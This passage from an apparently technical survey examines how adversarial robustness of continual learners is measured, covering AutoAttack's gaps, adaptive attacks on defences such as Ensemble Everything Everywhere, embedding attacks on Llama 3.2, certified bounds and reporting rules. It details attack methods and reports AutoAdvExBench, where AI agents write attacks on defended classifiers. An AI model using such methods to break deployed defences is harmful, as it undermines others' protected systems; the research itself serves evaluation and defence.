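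Pairing doesn't make up for having very few runs. Du trained pairs of ordinary classifiers on three shared seeds and tested the differences by randomly flipping their signs, to see how often chance would produce an average at least as large. The p-value never fell below 0.24, even for a text classifier that gained about a point on average and improved on every seed. Three differences have only eight possible sign patterns. Even when every seed favors the same method, two of the eight (all positive and all negative) give an average as far from zero as the observed one, so the smallest possible p-value is about 2/8, or 0.25, however large the gain. Du suggests that five or more seeds would give the test reasonable power, but with five the minimum is 2/32, or about 0.06, so reaching the usual 0.05 threshold takes at least six.

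## Which model, task and output does the attack target?

A continual learner may have a separate head for each task, a rule for choosing between heads, and a saved copy of its weights from every stage of training. An attack has to target the same combination of head, rule and weights that the test measures. Otherwise, the learner usually looks more robust than it is, even when the attack and the budget are well chosen.

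### One head or every class so far

Suppose a model trained on Split MNIST receives an image of a 1. Its logits are 5 for "1", 1 for "0", 4.5 for "7" and less for every other digit. In the task-incremental setting, the model also receives a label saying that the image comes from the first task, so it chooses only between "0" and "1", and the attacker has to close a gap of 4. In the class-incremental setting, it chooses among all the digits, including "7", so the attacker has to close a gap of only 0.5.

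If an image shows a "1", a change that makes "0" score higher than "1" causes an error in both settings, but a change that makes only "7" score higher causes an error only in the class-incremental setting. For the same set of logits, true robust accuracy can therefore never be higher in the class-incremental setting than in the task-incremental one.

Task-incremental figures are also easier to inflate, because a model that always answers "0" is right on half the images of a two-class task under any attack. Mi and colleagues report that ER + TRADES on Split CIFAR-10 has 51.3% accuracy under PGD in the task-incremental setting and 15.7% in the class-incremental setting. The task-incremental figure is about three times as high, but a model with one fixed answer per task would get 50%.

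*SHIELD* includes results for both settings. In its class-incremental test, a prediction counts as correct only if the model gets both the task and the class right. The last column below gives the share of correctly classified images that AutoAttack broke:

| Benchmark | Setting | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | Task-incremental | 97.96 | 80.08 | 18.3 |
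| | Class-incremental | 97.46 | 79.76 | 18.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Task-incremental | 98.32 | 82.91 | 15.7 |
| | Class-incremental | 42.32 | 36.90 | 12.8 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Task-incremental | 67.45 | 63.08 | 6.5 |
| | Class-incremental | 23.11 | 15.17 | 34.4 |
| Split miniImageNet | Task-incremental | 62.67 | 57.90 | 7.6 |
| | Class-incremental | 19.16 | 12.66 | 33.9 |

(The task-incremental rows are for SHIELD with mixup. The class-incremental results do not name the variant, but their clean accuracy on Permuted MNIST is higher than the 93.58% that the version without mixup reached even when it knew the task.)

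On Split CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack is 48 points lower in the class-incremental setting than in the task-incremental setting. Most of that difference also appears on clean images, because the class-incremental model often picks the wrong task. But the attack also makes the model misclassify about a third of the images it would otherwise get right, compared with 6.5% in the task-incremental setting.

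Kim and Lee credit *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Khan, Zaidi and colleagues, 2023) with first showing that continual learners are vulnerable. Khan and colleagues attacked MNIST learners in all three settings with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which searches for the smallest input change that causes a misclassification. They also ran targeted versions, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class, and concluded that an attacker can make a learner misclassify inputs from any class as a chosen class from any other task.

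The class-incremental result supports this. The learner was iCaRL, with a clean accuracy of 90.4%, and untargeted CW reduced it to 0.1%. Targeted CW left 10.0%, which is what complete success looks like. If every image ends up in the chosen class, only the tenth of the images that already belonged there stay correct. (The captions call these figures reductions in accuracy, but they make sense only as the accuracy that remained.)

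The task-incremental results are less useful. EWC kept 23.6% accuracy under untargeted FGSM, 63.1% under PGD and 98.5% under CW, the last of which equals its clean accuracy. This is the reverse of the expected order, so the settings or the code were probably wrong. A task-incremental head also has no output for classes from other tasks, so an attacker cannot make it assign an image to one of them.

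### Heads with two, five or a hundred classes

Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10 have two classes per task, which is too few for AutoAttack's DLR loss, which needs three logits, or its targeted version, which needs four. A five-class head has enough logits for both but only four wrong classes to target, and AutoAttack targets nine by default.

Early versions of the official code crashed with an index error when there were too few classes. The current code counts the classes first and prints a warning if there are too few, but it does not change the settings. On a five-class head, it should target each of the four wrong classes, then stop with an error when it tries to target a fifth, unless it has already succeeded on every image.

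SHIELD's tasks on Split miniImageNet and TinyImageNet have five classes each, and Krukowski and colleagues report using the standard version of AutoAttack with default parameters. If each head had exactly five outputs, they must have lowered the number of targets or used different code. The PyTorch attack library torchattacks, for example, sets the number of targets to the number of classes minus one. Using four targets would not weaken the test, since they cover every wrong class, but "standard" and "default" would then not fully describe the attack that ran.

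With three classes, untargeted DLR can replace the targeted version. With two, the user has to drop DLR altogether, which leaves APGD-CE, FAB and Square Attack. This costs less than one might expect. If m is the correct logit minus the wrong one, then

cross-entropy = log(1 + e^(−m))

Cross-entropy always rises as m falls, so its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of −m. There is also only one wrong class, so the lost probability cannot spread among several. Rounding is still a danger, because in single precision the gradient becomes zero by the time m is a little over 100. An attack can avoid this by maximising −m directly.

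In the task-incremental setting, many learners have one output layer for all classes and ignore the other tasks' logits, so the attack must ignore them too. If AutoAttack uses all ten logits in the example above, it can stop as soon as the logit for "7" exceeds the logit for "1". The task-incremental test then ignores "7" and counts the image as correct. AutoAttack also skips every image that the model gets wrong when all ten logits are compared, although the model may get it right when only its task's logits are compared.

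This may explain why Mi and colleagues found higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD in most of their task-incremental comparisons. Their CIFAR-10 tasks have two classes each, so DLR cannot have run on the two relevant logits alone. Setting the other logits to minus infinity, a common way to hide them, would not have helped, because it makes DLR's denominator infinite. The loss is then zero or undefined and gives the attack no direction. Setting them to a large negative number works better, because the denominator is then almost constant and untargeted DLR behaves like the CW loss.

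Large heads have the opposite problem, because nine targets leave out most of the wrong classes. A class-incremental learner whose output layer grows with each task has ten classes after the first task of Split CIFAR-100, so nine targets cover every wrong class. After the last task they cover 9 of 99. These are the wrong classes with the highest logits, which are not always the easiest to reach. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir choose the targets differently in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, their attack succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and on some others, and it ran five times faster.

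AutoAttack's search therefore becomes less complete as the learner adds classes. If AutoAttack misses more adversarial examples at the end of training than at the start, backward transfer will understate the forgetting. Trying all 99 targets avoids this problem but needs eleven times as many targeted runs.

### When the model has to infer the task

SHIELD's class-incremental procedure adds another step that an attacker can exploit. The hypernetwork generates one classifier per task, and every classifier processes the image. SHIELD then takes its answer from the classifier with the lowest entropy:

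entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the classifier gives to its own classes. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability, so the procedure trusts the most confident classifier. An attacker can win without changing any classifier's answer, as in this invented example with two-class tasks:

| | Right task's classifier | Entropy | Wrong task's classifier | Entropy | Task chosen |
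|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 95% / 5% | 0.20 | 90% / 10% | 0.33 | Right |
| After the attack | 80% / 20% | 0.50 | 90% / 10% | 0.33 | Wrong |

The right classifier still scores the correct class highest by a wide margin, but SHIELD no longer uses that classifier. An attack designed only to change that classifier's output would count this image as a failure and might discard the altered version.

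Krukowski and colleagues infer the task from the altered image, as a realistic test must. They do not specify which classifier's gradients the attacks followed, but their results contain some clues. The official AutoAttack code returns an image unaltered if none of its attacks succeeds. If it had attacked only the right task's classifier, then SHIELD would have chosen the task for the surviving images exactly as it does for clean ones. The attack should then have broken about the same share of images as in the task-incremental setting. The second column below is the accuracy that this assumption predicts:

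| Benchmark | Predicted under AutoAttack (%) | Reported under AutoAttack (%) | Reported under FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 79.7 | 79.8 | 77.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 35.7 | 36.9 | 12.0 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 21.6 | 15.2 | 9.8 |
| Split miniImageNet | 17.7 | 12.7 | 9.5 |

The reported accuracy is close to the prediction on both MNIST benchmarks. On the photographic benchmarks, it is 5 to 6 points below the prediction, so the attack seems to have also disturbed the choice of task, intentionally or not.

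The problem is clearest on Rotated MNIST. When the model knew the task, FGSM and AutoAttack left almost the same accuracy, 83.0% and 82.9%. When it had to infer the task, FGSM left 12.0% and AutoAttack left 36.9%. FGSM's slightly larger budget (25/255 against 20/255) may explain part of this gap. But FGSM also alters every image by the full budget, which can make the right classifier less confident even where its answer stays the same. The AutoAttack figure is therefore probably well above the model's true robust accuracy.

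A better test would attack both steps. For each image, it would first try to change the right classifier's answer. Then, for each wrong task, it would try to raise the right classifier's entropy above that of the wrong task's classifier. Ordinary PGD can do this by following the gradient of the difference between the two entropies. An image would count as robust only if the complete procedure still gave the correct answer after every run. Ten tasks would require ten runs per image, about as many as the targeted part of AutoAttack makes.

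### Classifiers that compare features with class means

iCaRL raises a similar question. It trains a network with an ordinary output layer but classifies by the nearest class mean. The network turns an image x into a list of features φ(x), and iCaRL picks the class whose average features μ, computed from stored images, are closest. Training on new classes can shift the output layer and the class means by different amounts. An image that makes the output layer wrong may therefore leave the nearest-mean rule right, and an attack on the output layer would overstate iCaRL's robustness.

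The solution is to use the distances as logits:

logit for class c = −‖φ(x) − μ_c‖²

The class with the highest logit is then the one iCaRL picks, and the gradient passes through the features to the pixels as usual. If the features and class means all have length 1, as in iCaRL's standard form, these logits lie between −4 and 0. With ten classes, the probability of the correct class is then at most 86%, so overconfidence cannot make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

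Kim and Lee do not specify which of the two outputs they attacked. In their iCaRL results on Split MNIST, FGSM and PGD have identical success rates to three decimal places at all five stages, from 77.4% with examples made on the first model to 95.3% with examples made on the last. AutoAttack on the last model also reaches exactly 95.3%. For each of the other three learners, the attacks' results differ at least slightly. Such different searches would rarely break exactly the same number of images, so something other than search quality probably limits the success rate on iCaRL.

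### Attacks made on an earlier version

An attacker may have an old copy of a model but not the current one. Kim and Lee studied this case by making adversarial examples on the model from each stage and testing them on the final model. They counted only images that the final model classifies correctly without an attack. These are the success rates on Split CIFAR-100 at 8/255, in per cent, for examples made on the first model and on the final model itself:

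| Learner | FGSM: first | FGSM: final | PGD: first | PGD: final | AutoAttack: first | AutoAttack: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 69.7 | 83.6 | 70.2 | 89.1 | 64.8 | 92.8 |
| GDumb | 70.1 | 80.2 | 70.6 | 94.4 | 11.0 | 96.8 |
| ER-ACE | 83.6 | 79.5 | 84.0 | 82.1 | 44.3 | 86.2 |
| ER-AML | 73.2 | 74.5 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 27.3 | 83.5 |

AutoAttack is the strongest of the three attacks when it targets the final model directly, but the weakest for all four learners when its examples are generated on any of the nine earlier models. For ER-AML, even its examples from the ninth model succeed on only 37.5% of images, about half the rate of FGSM and PGD.

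AutoAttack's design suggests some reasons. It leaves an image unaltered if the earlier model already misclassifies it or if every attack fails on it, while FGSM and PGD alter it anyway. FAB, one of AutoAttack's attacks, also stops at the nearest decision boundary, which may have moved by the time the learner has finished training. Nobody has tested how much each contributes. Comparing attacks within a stage is safer than comparing stages, because the first model's examples cover only the first ten classes and the final model's cover all 100.

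Each entry in an accuracy matrix needs a new attack on the model at that stage. Reusing test images that were attacked when the learner had just learned their task would make the learner appear to gain robustness, when it had only changed from the model that was attacked. For ER-AML under AutoAttack, the reused images would turn 27% of the final model's correct predictions on the first task into errors, while a new attack does so for 83.5% across all tasks.

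Reused examples are still a threat. When Kim and Lee tested three methods that use adversarial training (TABA, FLAIR and FLAIR+), FGSM examples made on the ninth model succeeded on nearly half of the images. On Split MNIST, PGD examples made on iCaRL's fourth model succeeded on 94.1% of images for the fifth, while those made on the fifth succeeded on 84.3% for the fourth. Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference, and Kim and Lee conclude that later models are also easier to attack.

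Bunzel and Schwarte (2025), in *Evasion Attacks in Continual Learning*, found similar transfer on CIFAR-10 in the class-incremental setting. FGSM and PGD examples largely kept working as the model learned new classes, though their success depended on how similar the new classes were to the old ones. Adversarial training improved robustness by about 30% on average but lowered clean accuracy.

Targeted examples fade much faster, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*. In their threat model, the attacker has the first model, which knows 10 classes, and wants a single perturbation that pushes any image into a chosen class, even after the model has grown to 100 classes. Their method, SAE, also uses CLIP, a public model that links images with text, to steer the perturbation towards general features of the chosen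 class. These are success rates averaged over ten target classes and nine learning methods:

| Attack | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 50.07 | 29.71 |
| UnivIntruder | 32.49 | 2.11 |
| MIFGSM (repeated FGSM steps with momentum) | 21.64 | 20.84 |
| AIM | 19.32 | 2.33 |
| CleanSheet | 3.46 | 0.05 |
| GAKer | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| CGNC | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues report that SAE beats the mean of the six competing methods by 31.28 points on average. It beats the best competing method by 17.6 points on one dataset and 8.9 points on the other.

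A low success rate here is not evidence of a robust learner, because a model that has forgotten the target class seldom predicts it for any image, altered or not. SAE always targeted one of the first ten classes. On CIFAR-100, it succeeded on 85.3% of images against PodNet, which is designed to preserve old features, but on only 9.4% against plain fine-tuning, where the model had forgotten those classes.

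### Language models

For a language model, the attacker's choice includes what to alter. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* trains Llama 3.2 3B, a small open language model, on four classification tasks and two text-generation tasks in sequence. It then tests the model in five ways, four of which alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model:

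| Test | What it alters | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 5 steps | Embeddings | ℓ2 norm of 0.1 |
| PGD, 10 steps | Embeddings | ℓ2 norm of 0.1 |
| Random noise | Embeddings | ℓ2 norm of 0.1 |
| FGSM | Embeddings | 0.0005 per value |
| Synonyms and typing errors | Words | 10% of words (classification) or 5% (generation) |

The paper averages the five results. The scores combine accuracy with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text. Plain sequential training scored 55.2 on clean text and 37.5 across the tests, while the full method scored 56.6 and 44.2. Backward transfer across the tests improved from −7.5 to −0.4.

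This kind of average is a poor measure of the worst case, because random noise does not search for errors. If noise did not harm the plain model, that model's average under the other four tests would be 33.0. The method also trains on embedding perturbations with the same ℓ2 budget of 0.1, which gives it some advantage in these tests.

Image budgets don't suit attacks on text embeddings. A budget of 8/255 makes sense for images because pixels have a fixed range and people can judge whether a change of that size is visible. Embedding values have no fixed range, and their scale differs from model to model. The ℓ2 budget also applies to the whole text, so a longer text gets a smaller change per token (a word or part of one). With one-step PGD, the average change per token was 0.0075 for tweets and 0.0013 for news articles.

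FGSM's budget behaves differently because it applies to each value separately. Llama 3.2 3B represents each token with 3,072 values, so the ℓ2 norm of a full FGSM change to n tokens is

0.0005 × √(3,072 × n)

This equals 0.1 at about 13 tokens and 0.63 at 512, the longest input in the experiments. On a long article, FGSM can therefore make a change six times as large as PGD's, so comparing the two would partly measure text length.

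The altered embeddings also need not match any text. When the researchers replaced each embedding altered by one-step PGD with the nearest one in the vocabulary, they always recovered the original text. An attacker who can only submit text could not carry out this attack. The word changes are the relevant test for that attacker, and their budget is a share of the words, which has no pixel equivalent.

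## Does AutoAttack measure the true robustness?

AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and how close that bound is to the true value depends on the defence. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, stronger attacks usually find few further adversarial examples. But AutoAttack can miss most adversarial examples when a defence processes the image in an unusual way. One such model from 2024 had 62% accuracy under AutoAttack and 11% under an attack written specifically for it. Better attacks can only lower the upper bound, so establishing a lower bound requires a proof that no attack can succeed.

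### One standard attack or a new one for each defence?

Authors often tested their own defences badly, even when they tried to follow published guidelines. Croce and Hein blamed the lack of a reliable test that needs no tuning for each new defence, so they wanted a common standard. With AutoAttack, authors can't make a defence look better by choosing a poor step size, by accident or on purpose.

The other view is that every defence needs an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. The attacker looks for the part of the defence that makes the gradients misleading and finds a way around it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) argues that off-the-shelf tools such as AutoAttack are not sufficient, and that authors should try every strategy they can before claiming robustness.

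The two views are closer than they look. Croce and Hein co-authored that paper, and in 2020 they had already written that AutoAttack was not "the ultimate adversarial attack" but should become "the minimal test for any new defense". The remaining disagreement is mostly practical. An adaptive attack takes skill and time, and its strength depends on who writes it. If a defence's developers put little effort into the attack, its failure to break the defence is no better evidence of robustness than the failure of a badly tuned PGD attack.

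### A defence that AutoAttack overrated

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, needs no adversarial training. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise, and passes them all through the network together. It then collects class scores from several layers and combines them with an operation called CrossMax:

1. Shift each layer's scores so that its top class scores zero.
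2. Shift each class's scores so that its highest score in any layer is zero.
3. For each class, keep only the third-highest score across the layers.

CrossMax prevents any single layer from determining the result. But a small change to the image can change which layer has the third-highest score, so the gradient is unreliable for finding adversarial examples.

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255. They averaged ten runs, because the predictions are random. Each row that begins with a plus sign adds to the attack above it:

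| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + examples made on a model without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

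Even plain PGD beat AutoAttack, probably because its many steps made it less sensitive to the randomness. On CIFAR-10, the single change that helped most was to replace CrossMax with a simple average. Zhang and colleagues found adversarial examples for that easier model, then tested them on the real one. With only 100 images, each accuracy could be off by up to 10 points, but that is far too little to explain a 51-point gap.

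Two existing tests would have revealed the problem. The first plots the loss around an image. The plot showed sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues held the random choices constant. The second checks the attack by retraining the model's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then running the original attack. A sound attack should nearly always succeed, but this one succeeded only 60% of the time.

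Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also pointed to the model's interpretable gradients. An attack that started from a blank image and targeted the class "cat" produced cat-like features. Many robust models have such gradients, but this model has them with very little robustness.

The adaptive attack initially had a bug. It ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the changes were up to ten times larger than the defence allowed. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate script. The bug is one reason to prefer standard code, which many people have used and inspected.

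### Stronger attacks on adversarially trained models

Adversarially trained models usually have no component like CrossMax to work around, so an attacker can only search better. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, changed the loss. Their probability margin attack (PMA) maximises

probability margin = highest probability of a wrong class − probability of the correct class

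The probability margin is positive exactly when the model is wrong. In the earlier example from Liu, Hu and colleagues, using cross-entropy to choose between two altered images selects the one the model still classifies correctly. The margin is −0.101 for that image and 0.228 for the one the model misclassifies, so choosing the image with the larger margin gives the right result.

PMA works in two stages. In a 100-step run, the first 25 steps either raise the best wrong class's probability or lower the correct class's, and the remaining steps use the full margin between the two probabilities. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks towards zero. Xie and colleagues tested 29 of the most robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard and report that PMA consistently beat the other individual attacks. They also combine PMA with other attacks in two ensembles that balance strength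 against computing time.

PMA could fail on a model with inflated logits, however well it does on the leaderboard. When a model is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient of PMA's probability margin vanishes, just as the cross-entropy gradient does. AutoAttack's DLR loss avoids this problem.

A longer search may add very little on such models. On the model by Qin and colleagues, 180 PGD restarts gained 0.03 points. The clearer advantage of a newer attack such as MALT is its speed. For a continual learner, that speed may matter more than the last fraction of a point, because the attack has to be run for every entry in the accuracy matrix.

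The choice of test images can also matter. Xie and colleagues built a set of one million images from a public collection of captioned pictures and attacked adversarially trained ImageNet models on it. They found a significant gap between robustness on this set and on the usual ImageNet test images, which a stronger attack on the usual images would not have revealed.

### Can AI agents write adaptive attacks?

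If an AI agent could write a good adaptive attack, the expert time needed would no longer be a reason to skip it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 75 defences for image classifiers. The agent receives each defence's code and a paper describing it, and must produce images that fool the defended classifier. Fifty-one are implementations of defences from research papers, and the other 24 come from a self-study course that rewrote published defences to make them easy to analyse.

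An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Many of the agents' difficulties seem to have come from applying an attack to messy research code. Giving a model the paper that described a successful attack on a defence did not significantly raise its success rate.

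These results date from March 2025. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so 21% is a historical baseline and not an estimate of what agents can do now.

Attacking a defended model suits automation because success is easy to check. Anyone can run the model on the altered images to see whether it misclassifies them, and confirm that each image is within the perturbation budget. As with any other attack, an agent's failure does not prove that the model is robust.

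Old code may be as much of an obstacle to measuring true robustness as the attack itself, because researchers can't write an adaptive attack for a model they can't run. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 varied defence papers with public code but could get the code for only 46 to run. The rest often failed because of outdated libraries or missing instructions.

### Certified accuracy as a lower bound

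A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within ε changes the model's prediction for a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that can be certified. Certification can fail for a robust image, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

*SHIELD* bases its proofs on the interval bounds described earlier. To compute them, it multiplies the radius of the input range by the absolute values of a layer's weights, then applies the activation function to both ends of the resulting range. This works for functions that never decrease as their input grows, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

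Take a single neuron with weights (2, −1), no bias and a ReLU. The model predicts the correct class when the neuron's output is above 0.4. For the input (0.6, 0.4), the output is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. If an attacker can change each input by up to ε, the radius of the output is 2ε + ε = 3ε:

| ε | Possible outputs | Always above 0.4? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Yes, so the prediction is certified |
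| 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.4 | No |

An adversarial example exists at ε = 0.2, because the input (0.4, 0.6) gives an output of 0.2. The bounds are exact for one neuron.

Interval bounds can be too loose when neurons depend on the same inputs. Suppose a network has two copies of a neuron, h₁ and h₂, whose output stays between 0.5 and 1.1 at ε = 0.1, and it predicts the correct class when 2h₁ − h₂ is above 0.4. The copies always have equal outputs, so 2h₁ − h₂ never falls below 0.5 and no adversarial example exists. But interval bounds allow h₁ to be at its lowest while h₂ is at its highest, which gives 2 × 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.1, so the proof of robustness fails. SHIELD's worst-case training loss counters such errors by favouring weights that keep the bounds tight.

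Together, a certificate and an attack enclose the true value:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If 550 of 1,000 images have a certificate and 700 survive AutoAttack, true robust accuracy on those images is between 55% and 70%. A better attack or a tighter proof could show whether the model is robust on the 150 images that survive AutoAttack but have no certificate.

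Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack must be measured on the same model and images, with the same norm and ε, except that the certificate may use a larger ε than the attack. A certificate at 4/255 also holds at 2/255, so certified accuracy at 4/255 is a lower bound on accuracy under an attack at 2/255. The reverse is not true, because a certificate at 2/255 doesn't cover the larger perturbations allowed at 4/255.

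Interval bounds are also cheap, since they take only two forward passes per image, while AutoAttack can take thousands.

### What SHIELD's certificates cover

Krukowski and colleagues call SHIELD the first certifiably robust continual learning method. They compare its certified accuracy (which they call verified accuracy) with its clean accuracy on all four main benchmarks as the model learns more tasks. With mixup, certified accuracy was close to clean accuracy and much higher than without mixup. But these results come from one seed and appear only as graphs, without a stated ε. The supplement to *SHIELD* also graphs certified accuracy on Permuted MNIST after the last task at different values of ε, again without printing the accuracies.

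The next table compares the radius that SHIELD with mixup used in training with the AutoAttack budget. Its last column shows whether a certificate at the training radius would also hold at that budget:

| Benchmark | Training radius | AutoAttack budget | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Would the certificate hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 2.6/255 | 20/255 | 80.08 | No |
| Rotated MNIST | 2.6/255 | 20/255 | 82.91 | No |
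| Split CIFAR-100 | 1.3/255 | 2/255 | 63.08 | No |
| Split miniImageNet | 2/255 | 2/255 | 57.90 | Yes |

On Permuted MNIST, true robust accuracy at 20/255 is therefore at most about 80%, but a certificate at the training radius gives no lower bound on it. The smaller SHIELD model trained at 25/255 is a better candidate for a two-sided bound. It kept 88.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a certificate at its training radius would also hold at 20/255.

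Split miniImageNet is the only one of the four benchmarks where AutoAttack and certification use the same budget, 2/255, so their bounds on robust accuracy can be compared directly. Clean accuracy was 62.67%, almost 5 points higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. If certified accuracy on the same models were higher than accuracy under AutoAttack, one of the figures would have to be wrong.

A lower bound would be especially useful on Split CIFAR-100. When Krukowski and colleagues switched off the worst-case loss there, accuracy was still 56.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 64.6% on clean images. Mixup alone may make the model fairly robust at such a small budget, or AutoAttack may have missed many adversarial examples. An adaptive attack could help show which explanation is right.

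Krukowski and colleagues also ask whether certificates remain valid after training on later tasks. They define an image's margin as the correct class's lowest possible logit minus the highest possible logit of any other class. If later training changes each logit by at most Δ, the correct class's logit can fall by Δ while another rises by Δ, so the certificate remains valid if the margin is greater than 2Δ. For example, if the margin is 0.6 and Δ is 0.2, a margin of at least 0.2 remains.

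Among images that had a certificate just after the model learned their task, 97.7% met this condition at the end of training on Permuted MNIST, 95.6% on Rotated MNIST and 99.0% on Split CIFAR-100. These percentages exclude images that had no certificate to begin with, so they are not certified accuracies. If only 10 of 100 images had a certificate and all 10 kept it, the result would be 100%.

The check is also incomplete because the supplement's formula measures Δ at the unaltered image, while a guarantee depends on the largest change anywhere within the budget. As the earlier comparison of GPM and DGP showed, new training can leave the output for an image unchanged and still make that output easier for an attacker to change. Recomputing the interval bounds with the final weights avoids this problem, so the graph for Permuted MNIST is better evidence that certificates last.

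### Which checks continual learners have had

Ru and colleagues tested DGP and its seven rivals only with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. The SHIELD paper used the same three attacks and added certificates. Neither paper reports an adaptive attack. Mi and colleagues tried one on their own method, but it was much weaker than standard AutoAttack, so it cannot tighten the upper bound on true robustness.

Some of these learners need an adaptive attack more urgently than others. DGP changes how the network trains, but the trained network is an ordinary classifier with no special processing to bypass. An adaptive attack on it would mostly vary the loss, the logit scale and the number of restarts. SHIELD is similar when it is given the task. In the class-incremental setting, it also picks a task by comparing entropies, and an attacker can target that choice. The certificates cover each task's classifier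 separately, so they don't rule out an attack that makes SHIELD pick the wrong task. Krukowski and colleagues claim substantial certified robustness in this setting too, but the results they give for it are accuracies under attack. A certificate for the whole procedure would also need bounds on the entropies.

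## What must be reported for a fair comparison?

Readers can't compare many of the robust accuracies published for continual learners, because the papers leave out details such as the number of PGD steps or the meaning of a symbol. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for ordinary classifiers, including each item because it would have exposed a mistake in a real evaluation. They warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item, while the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences of the time, did not.

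Croce and colleagues set stricter rules for RobustBench, which currently admits only models that have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and run no optimisation while classifying. Models that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without being more robust, so a continual learner that breaks one needs an adaptive attack as well as AutoAttack. Neither source covers task sequences, which require more detail about the model and each stage of training.

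### Attack settings

Authors should give these details for every attack they run:

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Norm and ε | Two attacks are comparable only at a matched budget. |
| Pixel range, and where any rescaling happens | Typical CIFAR-10 code divides pixel values by about 0.25. A budget of 8/255 on the rescaled values is only about 2/255 on the original ones. |
| Loss, and the logits it uses | The cross-entropy gradient can vanish, and a task-incremental attack should ignore other tasks' logits. |
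| Step size and number of steps | Together they limit how far the attack can travel. A convergence check shows whether they were enough. |
| Random starts and restarts | An image counts as broken if any run succeeds, so more runs can only lower the accuracy. |
| Software versions | AutoAttack changed two of its four attacks in August 2020. |
| Changed defaults and warnings | A "custom" AutoAttack may contain a single attack, and small heads force changes to the targeted ones. |
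| Number of test images | A small sample can move the result more than the choice of attack does. |

RobustBench's tutorial shows why a paper should report which test images it used. The tutorial runs a reduced version of AutoAttack, with two attacks instead of four, on 50 CIFAR-10 images and gets 52% robust accuracy. The full version gives 59.5% for the same model on the whole test set. A weaker attack should leave accuracy higher, so the lower figure must come from the choice of images.

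Software versions can affect accuracy even without an attack. Croce and colleagues found that different versions of two common libraries changed a model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, probably because the versions resize images slightly differently.

Authors should report the largest change to any pixel value, which AutoAttack prints and which should be 0.03137 when the limit is 8/255. Saving the altered images lets others check this value. Authors should also report any gradient-masking warning, which appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks.

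### Model and training

The most important details to report are the continual-learning setting and the output heads, because they determine how many wrong answers the attacker can aim for. The size of the replay buffer matters almost as much. On Split CIFAR-10, FLAIR, the method of Cho and colleagues, had 17.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with no stored images and 27.7% with 2,000. Comparing learners with different buffer sizes would therefore partly measure the effect of buffer size.

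Architecture has a similar effect. On the RobustBench leaderboard, one training method reached 60.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 and 64.2% with the larger WideResNet-70-16. RobustBench also records whether a model used extra training data. For a continual learner, this should include any pretraining, because the pretraining data may contain classes from later tasks.

Authors should also list every layer that is separate for each task, since later training cannot overwrite those weights. In the MNIST network of Ru and colleagues, each task has its own first layer, with 784 × 256 = 200,704 weights. The two layers that all tasks share have 68,096 weights in total. After ten tasks, about 97% of the network's weights are task-specific, so later training can overwrite a much smaller share of them than in a learner that shares all its layers.

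A paper needs to describe the defence in as much detail as the test, including the ε used in training. It also helps an outside attacker to know how the model chooses a task when none is specified and how many forward passes a prediction takes. An ordinary network needs one pass, while a class-incremental learner that runs one classifier per task needs ten for ten tasks.

### Results for every task and stage

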